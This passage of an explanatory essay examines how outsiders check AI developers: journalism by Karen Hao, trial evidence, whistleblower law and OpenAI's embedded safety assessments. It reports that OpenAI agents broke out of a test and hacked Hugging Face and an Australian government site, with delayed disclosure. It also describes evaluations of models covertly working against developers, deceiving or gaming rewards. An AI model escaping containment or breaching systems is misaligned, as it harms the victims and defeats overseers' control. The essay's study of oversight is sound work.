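Hao kept the maximum. She argued that researchers have not agreed on what discount to apply, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit at three existing data centres by 48 per cent. The wording "could use" is accurate, and one site in Oregon is weak evidence for a discount of 80 per cent. But the corrected sentence doesn't make clear that the number is a maximum, so most readers will take it as a forecast. Nobody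 can measure the actual use because, as WIRED (2025) reported, Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. WIRED's writer added that even the corrected request was "nothing to sneeze at" in a country with a nearly 15-year drought.

Hao's second correction was to her statement that AI worldwide could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that range, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, for withdrawal, meaning all the water that data centres and the power stations supplying them take from a source, including what they put back. It put consumption, the part that evaporates, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and made clear that the total includes water for generating electricity. Masley commended her for fixing both main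 errors but still disagreed with some of her presentation.

### Would access have prevented the mistake?

OpenAI's refusal to cooperate did not cause the error, because the company could not have helped with a figure from a Chilean water agency. In her reply to Masley, Hao said that the numbers had seemed strange to her before publication, and that a Chilean colleague had asked the agency whether it meant cubic metres. The agency never answered, so she and her colleague turned to Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the figure. Four fact-checkers had also worked on the draft.

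Dividing by 88,000 would have exposed the error without anyone's cooperation, and Hao has accepted that she should have made such a check. Google would also have had reason to object if it had seen the comparison in advance, which is a good argument for showing findings to any company a book criticises.

Company information matters more for the smaller dispute over likely and permitted use. Google could estimate far better than Hao or Masley how much water the data centre would need in a normal year. Companies often keep such figures private. In the same chapter, Hao describes how Uruguay's environment ministry withheld the water figures for another Google project as proprietary until a researcher sued.

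### Evidence from the Musk trial

Hao's claims about OpenAI itself faced a harder test in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman and Brockman went to trial in California. Musk accused them of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Altman accused him of trying to hobble a competitor. After three weeks, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because the verdict did not settle whether they had betrayed that plan, the evidence that emerged during the case is more useful for judging Hao's claims.

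Much of the trial evidence supports Hao's reporting. She had written that Altman agreed with people to their faces and disparaged them behind their backs. Murati testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Sutskever confirmed that he had gathered evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board, in a document he had earlier said was 52 pages long. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) also reports that he testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". According to CBS News, Toner said in video testimony that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. This matches the sequence in Hagey's book.

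The testimony is less independent than it looks, because Hao's and Hagey's accounts of the firing already centred on the people who testified. Murati repeated under oath what she reportedly told Toner in 2023, which makes it much less likely that either author misreported her, but she is still one witness with one view of Altman. Sutskever helped to organise the firing and later said he regretted it.

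Private notes from the time are stronger evidence, since nobody wrote them for a reporter or a jury. Fortune (2026) quoted notes that Brockman wrote in September 2017, while Musk was still involved. He called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that he had doubts about claiming that commitment. The notes fit Hao's argument that OpenAI's leaders behaved differently in private than they talked in public, and they suggest that the difference began before the Microsoft deal.

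In an interview reposted as Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026), Hao said it was good to see much of what she had discovered laid out in court, and the interviewer wrote that Hao felt vindicated. She has good grounds to feel that way about her reporting on Altman's conduct and the firing. But the testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner doesn't bear on her comparison of AI companies to empires, her chapters about workers in Kenya or water in South America, or how long OpenAI refused to speak to her.

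### Is Hao an advocate?

Some critics see Hao as a campaigner. She sits on the board of AI Now, a research institute that opposes the power of large technology companies, and is associated with the AI Resist List. Hao does not claim to be neutral. She told Masley that she states her philosophical stance openly in the book, and that most of his criticisms came down to differences over that stance.

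This openness lets readers allow for Hao's views, but it does not show whether a particular number is right. She first treated the confusion of consumption with withdrawal as one of those philosophical differences, then corrected it as an error a month later.

Both errors also favoured Hao's argument. Authors are less likely to keep checking a surprising number that supports their argument than one that undermines it, and some of the people who corroborated the Cerrillos figure may have shared her concerns. A reporter who depends on a movement for sources and goodwill has reasons to be lenient with it, much as an access journalist does with a company. Still, Hao published the calculation, credited the critic who found the mistake and had the text changed.

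The book's honours are weak evidence of its accuracy. TIME put Hao on its 2025 list of influential people in AI, and the National Book Critics Circle named the book a finalist for its nonfiction award, as Democracy Now! reported. Penguin Random House advertises *Empire of AI* with Tim Wu's phrase "excellent and deeply reported", from the New York Times, and Book Marks' page for *The Optimist* lists the same phrase as praise for Hagey. Several prominent publications recommended Hao's book during the six months when the Cerrillos figure went uncorrected.

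Hao's account of Altman can now be compared with Hagey's book, the New Yorker's reporting and sworn testimony. The closest check on her water figures came from Masley, who told WIRED that he was not an expert.

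## How else can outsiders check what an AI developer says?

A company's employees may answer a reporter even when its press office will not. In *‘Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell’* (2025), an interview with the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Hao said she relies heavily on LinkedIn, where people list their current and former employers, and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. For every investigation, she keeps a spreadsheet of sources that tracks whom she has contacted, who has replied and which interviews she has finished.

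The spreadsheet also records the terms of each conversation. "Off the record" usually means that the reporter may not publish what the source says, and "on background" that the reporter may publish it without the source's name. An author with hundreds of interviewees can't rely on memory to keep those promises, and one slip could get somebody fired. The spreadsheet would also help a company find a leaker, so the reporter has to guard it.

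Hao's main advice is never to assume that someone will refuse to talk. She also recommends telling the subject before publication what the story will contain, in a thorough "no surprises" email. She regrets not knowing how to write one early in her career. Her questions to OpenAI about her book served the same purpose.

Hao told GIJN that every journalist has an AI story in their region or on their beat, and that her favourite investigation was the one she did in Chile with Muriel Alarcón, a Chilean journalism professor. GIJN's *Karen Hao on AI Narratives Reporters Should Deconstruct* introduces a training video in which she suggests investigating hidden labour, data extraction and AI's environmental footprint. Reporters can find evidence on these subjects that a company's press office does not control. For example, a company that wants to build a data centre has to file documents with local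 authorities, and the neighbours can see what it builds. However, local sources in Cerrillos could not have told Hao how OpenAI tests its models.

A reporter needs insiders for that, and insiders have motives. An engineer who lost an argument about safety, or a former employee who left for a competitor, may know a great deal and still describe it unfairly. A careful reporter asks for documents or a second source, but when a source is anonymous, readers can't question them and have to trust that the reporter checked. The sworn evidence in the Musk trial let readers check some of Hao's reporting, but few investigations are followed by a trial.

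Technical claims are even harder to check. An employee may truthfully say that a model deceived its testers, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so once or in a tenth of all tests without logs that only the company has.

Money is another limit. Hao said newsrooms are less and less willing to pay for long investigations, and that many of her colleagues have left to work in communications at technology companies.

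### What protects insiders who talk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. At those companies, the provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out most staff, including many engineers who might notice a problem.

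The act protects a covered employee who reports information that they reasonably believe shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

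Reporters are not on the list of recipients. A safety researcher who gave Hao the same information would have no protection under SB 53.

The main federal proposal has the same gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would cover employees and contractors, including those outside safety teams. It would protect them when they report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, but only if they report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

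OpenAI's own policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies. The company has also run a 24-hour anonymous reporting line since April 2024. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company, and disclosed that it had discussed its assessment with OpenAI's leadership. Such a policy is worth having, but the company that wrote it also decides, at least at first, whether a dismissal counts as retaliation.

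A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed that these rules may do little to help someone who talks to outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after Brockman, by then its president, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to third-party safety organisations.

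Koch and his co-authors are advocates for whistleblowers, and they side with the researchers. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the dispute. If the three did only what their jobs required, OpenAI has punished people for helping outside evaluators, but it may have had good grounds if they did more than that. SB 53 would probably help them little in either case, because its list does not include outside evaluators or reporters. Whoever is right, colleagues who deal with outsiders have presumably become more careful, much as other reporters do after a company cuts one off.

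### Two accounts of OpenAI's agent incidents

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

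On 30 September MIT Technology Review, which had published Hao's profile six years earlier, ran an interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises it. Chen said the hacks were accidents that happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models. He said the known cases formed one cluster in May and June and involved the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. He also said the company now monitored all training runs, not just deployed models, and had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work.

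An outsider could not have supplied most of this or connected several breaches to the same models and procedures. The interview also gave reporters specific statements to check later. But Chen was explaining failures that involved research teams he oversaw, and readers had no logs to compare with his account.

He also could not have known that the cluster was complete. OpenAI was still reviewing records of agent activity dating back to January. On the day of the interview, it released a report on another breakout, the first since it had taken preventive measures. That breakout is hard to fit into a cluster from May and June.

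The Australian government knew much less about OpenAI's models, but it knew when the company had contacted it. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the prime minister had spoken to Altman to express the country's "extreme concern". Newsroom America adds that, according to the government, OpenAI took 84 days to report the breach, which affected the national health-care system. That delay is more damaging than anything in the summary of Chen's interview, and the government could publish it without OpenAI's permission. But the date of the notification doesn't show why the agents broke in, whether anyone delayed the message on purpose, or how many other organisations were still waiting for one. Koch quotes Altman's response to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

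SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But it defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach like the Australian one might not qualify. The act also does not require the company to tell the victim.

Employees provided information missing from both Chen's explanation and the Australian disclosure. According to Newsroom America, The New York Times reported that staff had warned executives, including Brockman, months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. Chen's remark that the company *now* monitors all training runs makes the warning more credible. An interview with an official is useful in this way even when the official is defending the company, provided the reporter has other evidence to compare it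 with.

### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, an outside organisation evaluates an AI company from inside, under agreed rules. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the final version also reveals little about the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model.

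OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations. They will mainly assess alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and the safeguards meant to catch models that don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the first three in the table, and Transluce describes its own plan in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

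| Assessor | Subject | Scope and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
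| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of the reward | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope, and OpenAI then gives the assessor what it thinks the work requires. This can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. A reporter on an office visit would not get this access. Transluce will also be able to read the raw reasoning that models write out before they answer, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can ask for more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

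The rules on talking to employees are tighter. Apollo may talk freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

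A rule like this protects readers from office gossip, but it also makes it hard for a worried employee to tell the assessors anything in confidence. Hao got much of her best material from employees who spoke to her that way.

OpenAI's protocols also address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive an unredacted copy of the report.

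The public will see less than the committee. OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be removed, though Apollo says OpenAI can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Chen, the agents behind the 2026 hacks were experimental models. If Transluce found a similar problem in a model that OpenAI never released, it would report it to the committee but not to the public.

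### Does the pilot match Altman's promise?

In September, after the Hugging Face hack, Altman said giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". NPR treats this as a vow and found that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of it. Transluce, which accepted the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. He called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that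 the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but readers can compare the published terms with Altman's statement.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There is a good case for starting with a cautious pilot, since training methods are among the company's most valuable secrets and Slack holds a lot of private conversation that has nothing to do with safety. But Altman could have made that case in September instead of endorsing something broader.

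Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but does not think the programme meets the pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said.

The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding as a result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Meinke's description a mischaracterisation. The full agreement would probably show who is right. Meinke could complain publicly because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions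 and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### How the terms compare with a press embed

A company can end a press embed by making the reporter leave. Transluce's published terms contain no rule about ending the pilot early, but OpenAI could presumably stop the work by withdrawing the devices, workspace and models it supplies. Losing access would hurt an assessor more than a reporter. Hao could still interview former employees after OpenAI cut off her access, but an assessor can't get an unreleased model elsewhere.

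Newsrooms and outside assessors differ more in how they publish. A newsroom should give the company time to reply, but it decides when to print and does not normally let the company edit the article. OpenAI can request cuts to the assessors' reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But Transluce's terms set no deadline for OpenAI's review, and a finding about a model matters less once a newer model has replaced it.

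A newsroom normally pays its own reporters. Similarly, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

Even an unpaid assessor could lose its access to the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. For now, all three depend on the company. Transluce expects to follow its six-week assessment with a broader one in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding how much access to give Transluce next at about the time it reads the first report.
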